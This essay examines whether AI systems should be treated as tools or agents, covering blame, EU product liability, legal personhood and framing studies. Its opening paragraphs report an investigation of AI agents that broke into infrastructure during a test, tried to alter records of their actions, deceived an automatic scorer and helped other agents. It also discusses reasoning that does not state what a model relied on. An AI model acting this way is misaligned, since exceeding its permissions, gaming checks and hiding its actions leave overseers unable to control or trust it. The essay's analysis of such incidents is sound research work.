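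OpenAI could also train two similar models, one with teamwork in its training and one without. If only the first helped other agents at its own expense, the company would know that the teamwork training caused the behaviour and how to reduce it. The first model could still have a goal of its own, since people also get many of their goals from their upbringing. Testing it on unrelated tasks, including tasks without a score, would be more informative, because a lasting goal should appear there too, while a response to one badly designed test should not.

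OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the set-up, which is some evidence against the model having a strong and lasting goal. This evidence is not conclusive, because people with firm goals also behave differently when their instructions and supervision change.

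The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when the model used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The reasoning from July is more credible than that result suggests, because it fits what the agents did next. It is also less likely to have been written with human readers in mind, since the agents tried to alter records of their actions but seemed unconcerned about their reasoning. Greenblatt reports that they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

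Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run these experiments on the model that mattered most. METR had no access to it, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that shortly before the investigation, METR had called for companies to examine the "motives" behind serious incidents and how they arose, ideally with independent researchers.

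OpenAI's planned remedy may provide some of the missing evidence. The company is training new models to recognise impossible tasks and stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. If a future model gives up on an impossible task as intended, but still sacrifices its own work to help agents it has never dealt with before, the goal of passing a test could not explain that sacrifice.

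## What follows from calling AI a tool or an agent

Calling an AI system a tool or an agent can affect whom people blame when it does harm and who they decide should pay. It can also affect how companies design such systems and how much customers trust them. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf and can commit that person to a contract. An AI system can be an agent in the philosophical sense or the industry's sense without being one in law.

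### Blame for a purchase nobody asked for

Suppose Ana, the nurse, asks an AI agent to reorder her weekly groceries. Her usual muesli is out of stock, so the system picks another brand. The new one contains hazelnuts, and the system has access to a note saying that Ana is allergic to them. It also takes out a year's delivery subscription for €120, because that lowers the charge for each order. Ana eats the muesli without reading the label and spends two days in hospital.

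Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that the program can't be to blame. The standard account explains action by beliefs and desires, and she adds an intention that comes from the person's freedom. For example, two men may both believe that a woman is about to do something terrible, and both want to stop her, yet only one picks up a gun. Computers meet Johnson's other conditions, since their internal states cause behaviour that can harm people, but they have no such intentions. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious.

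Johnson doesn't conclude that computers are morally neutral. A landmine may kill a child years after a war. Nobody meant to kill that child, but the people who designed and placed the mine are still part of the explanation. She thinks designer, program and user act together in the same way. If a program learns, its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but this doesn't excuse them. It means they are engaging in "risky behavior".

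In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency because they pursue goals and can set sub-goals. But she argues that their overall goals come from people, so responsibility belongs to designers and to the institutions that approve their systems. In one of her examples, a toy robot learns to run around a flat to entertain a child, and injures the child. Much like Ana's shopping agent, the robot served its intended goal but broke a safety norm that its makers should have built in.

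The main objection comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts hold people morally responsible only if they had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and were free to act otherwise. Neither Ana nor anyone at the company chose the muesli or knew that the program would choose it. Many people also contributed, including those who trained the model and those who wrote the shopping software. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing and a confusing display, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

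Matthias is right that nobody may have foreseen the particular act, but people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they didn't foresee the exact harm, like a driver who speeds past a school. What counts as careless also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, programs that copy themselves, and was surprised by how fast it spread. Nobody would accept that surprise as an excuse today. After the incidents of 2026, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised that AI agents exceed their instructions. If the company let its system choose substitutes without checking for allergies, it was careless, but if it tested the system thoroughly and a rare failure still got through, there may be nobody to blame.

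Popa doesn't fully close this gap. She says designers should prevent such failures in later versions, which is good advice but doesn't show that anyone was at fault the first time. We also can't excuse a system solely because its goals come from humans. A shop assistant works towards her employer's goals, yet she is to blame if she knowingly sells nuts to a customer with an allergy, because she understands the danger and could refuse.

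In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) therefore uses a test from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. To be responsible, an agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and control which one it chooses. Dai accepts that AI systems might come to represent complex moral judgements but doubts that they have the control to act on them. This doubt is stronger for a chatbot, whose advice a person can ignore, than for a system that can pay with Ana's card.

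In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed treating artificial agents somewhat like dogs, which people correct without holding them morally responsible. The company could retrain or withdraw Ana's shopping agent, but neither step would compensate her for her time in hospital.

### Software as a product

Law can make somebody pay without finding anybody to blame. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, lists software among the products to which such rules apply. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved the date forward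 by a day.)

A company counts as the manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name, even if another company made it. The firm that sells Ana's shopping agent therefore can't avoid her claim by referring her to the developer of the agent's language model. That developer may also be liable if the model was a defective component. The firm also can't exclude its liability in the terms and conditions.

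Ana would have to show that the software was less safe than a person is entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume a defect unless the company disproves it. The court may reduce her compensation because she didn't read the label. The company can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Matthias's point therefore applies under the directive only in a much narrower form, because it isn't enough that this company failed to foresee the problem.

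The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Ana could claim for her hospital costs and lost pay, but not for the €120 subscription. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear such losses themselves. Ana might still have a claim under national contract law.

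Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows programs called "electronic agents" to form contracts. Its official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is generally responsible for the results. An American in Ana's position might therefore have to pay for the subscription, even though she never asked for it. The two labels don't conflict, because "agent" describes what the program does and "tool" determines who is responsible for it.

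The directive takes effect through national laws, and countries have moved at different speeds. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft law as of 4 December.

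European politicians also disagree about whether product liability is enough. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist parties are divided on the question.

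None of these rules depends on a definition of an AI agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) found no widely adopted, binding definition of "agentic AI" in major treaties, statutes or regulations. They argue that legislators should look at developers' choices, such as which instructions and permissions to give a system. In Ana's case, the relevant choice was to let the software buy substitutes and subscriptions without asking her. But Osmond and Jego go too far when they claim that a system's instructions and permitted tools strictly limit its purpose, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instructions that ruled out what they did.

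### Legal persons without minds

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, though hardly anyone thinks a company is conscious. New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River in 2017. Slave-owning societies denied it to people who were obviously conscious. Legal status therefore need not depend on the answer to the philosophical question. A parliament could make an AI system a legal person without thinking it had a mind, or refuse even if it had one.

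Harari, who contrasts AI with a knife, has asked whether states will recognise AI systems as legal persons. He argues that companies have always depended on people to make their decisions, but an AI could run a company itself. The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested that American law may already allow something close to this. Someone could set up a company, write into its founding agreement that the company must do whatever a program decides, and then leave. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement.

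At least three American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. These laws might not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person would be the company, not the program.

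Legislators in Ohio introduced a broader bill, House Bill 469, in 2025. It would prevent AI systems from owning property, managing a company or marrying, and would make people responsible for the harm these systems cause. It would also declare AI systems non-sentient, which legislators can't settle by a vote the way they can settle who may own property. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it. A similar bill in Missouri did not pass in 2025.

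The practical argument for personhood is that it would give victims somebody to sue. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use this status to avoid liability. If Ana's shopping agent were a legal person with no money, she could win her case and receive nothing. A law could require such systems to carry insurance, but it could also require the companies that sell them to carry it.

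Companies also differ from AI systems in ways that matter for blame. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, notes that people generally regard companies as moral agents, but argues that machines have an excuse because their designers determine the beliefs and desires on which they act. This argument is less convincing for systems whose training produces behaviour that nobody planned. A firmer difference is that companies consist of people, who can feel ashamed, pay fines or go to prison.

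### Supertools and teammates

Shneiderman, who objects to the word "agent", wants designers to build "supertools". McCarthy (2024) explains in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* that Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales and usually wants a system to have plenty of both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when. Users of a supertool should see what it proposes, choose and start an action, and then supervise it. A supertool would have shown Ana the new muesli and the subscription before paying for either.

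For chatbots, Shneiderman proposes a control panel beside the box where people type. It would have buttons and menus for the goal, style, tone and format of the answer, since people recognise an option more easily than they remember it. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. He also expects the panels to make clear that users are responsible for the results, but he reports no trial of the design. Asking users for approval may also not give them control in practice. If Ana has to approve forty groceries every week, she may stop reading the list and still get the hazelnuts.

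Other researchers prefer to think of AI systems as teammates. They object that cameras and satellite navigation do much simpler work than people now want from AI, and that a teammate doesn't have to resemble a human. Search dogs, for example, work in teams with people, who value them for abilities people lack. McCarthy finds this view compelling, partly because humans have so much experience of teamwork. He also points out that people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines, whatever designers call them. But that tendency is as much a reason for caution, because the word "teammate" could strengthen a false belief about the machine's intentions.

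People and AI could get better results together whether the AI is a supertool or a teammate, so such results aren't evidence for either label. In a 2019 study by Vasilios Duros and colleagues, which McCarthy describes, chemists predicted the outcome of experiments correctly about 66% of the time and a machine about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's choice of data, accuracy rose to about 76%.

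Experiments that vary only how researchers introduce a system are more informative. In 1996 Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a task with a computer. Those told that they and the computer depended on each other, and so had a common stake in the result, thought its information was better and followed it more. Giving the person and the computer a shared team identity had no such effect.

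James Walliser and colleagues compared the two words more directly in 2019. People who treated their partner, whether human or machine, as a teammate rather than a tool felt and behaved more like members of a team, but they didn't perform better. Performance improved in a second experiment, where the partners first agreed on goals and roles. Ana would similarly gain more from telling her shopping agent what it may buy than from calling it a colleague.

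A company that gives its AI a grander label may attract more customers but leave them less satisfied. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues introduced the same chatbot, secretly operated by people, with descriptions that suggested different levels of competence. People were more eager to try the chatbot when it sounded highly competent, but after using it, they rated it more highly if the description had been modest. None of these experiments used a modern AI agent that could spend people's money, so they can't show how much a label would affect trust in one.

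### How each word can mislead

Calling AI an agent may help companies avoid responsibility. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When he sought the money, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A Canadian tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in 2024. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

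Calling AI an agent may excuse its users more than its makers. In a 2020 study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, people read a short story about an AI system that produced art. When the story made the system sound like an agent rather than a tool, they held the artist who used it less responsible and the technologist who developed it more responsible. But a company with lawyers may be better at shifting blame than the people in the story were.

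The word "tool" can also express a rule about what people must do, rather than describe the machine. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which police may use AI only as a tool to support human decisions. A qualified person must review its output before the police rely on it against anyone. This protects people only if the reviewers form their own judgement, because a system can influence a decision even when an officer formally makes it.

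The same risk applies to private users. Someone who thinks of a writing assistant as just a tool may check its spelling without checking for slant. Most participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment failed to check for slant, but the experiment did not vary the word "tool", so it is unknown whether the word itself makes people less careful. The EU's product liability directive does not cover this risk, because it does not count a changed opinion or preference as an injury. The EU's AI Act does prohibit certain manipulative and deceptive uses of AI, and that ban can apply to a system that has no goals of its own.
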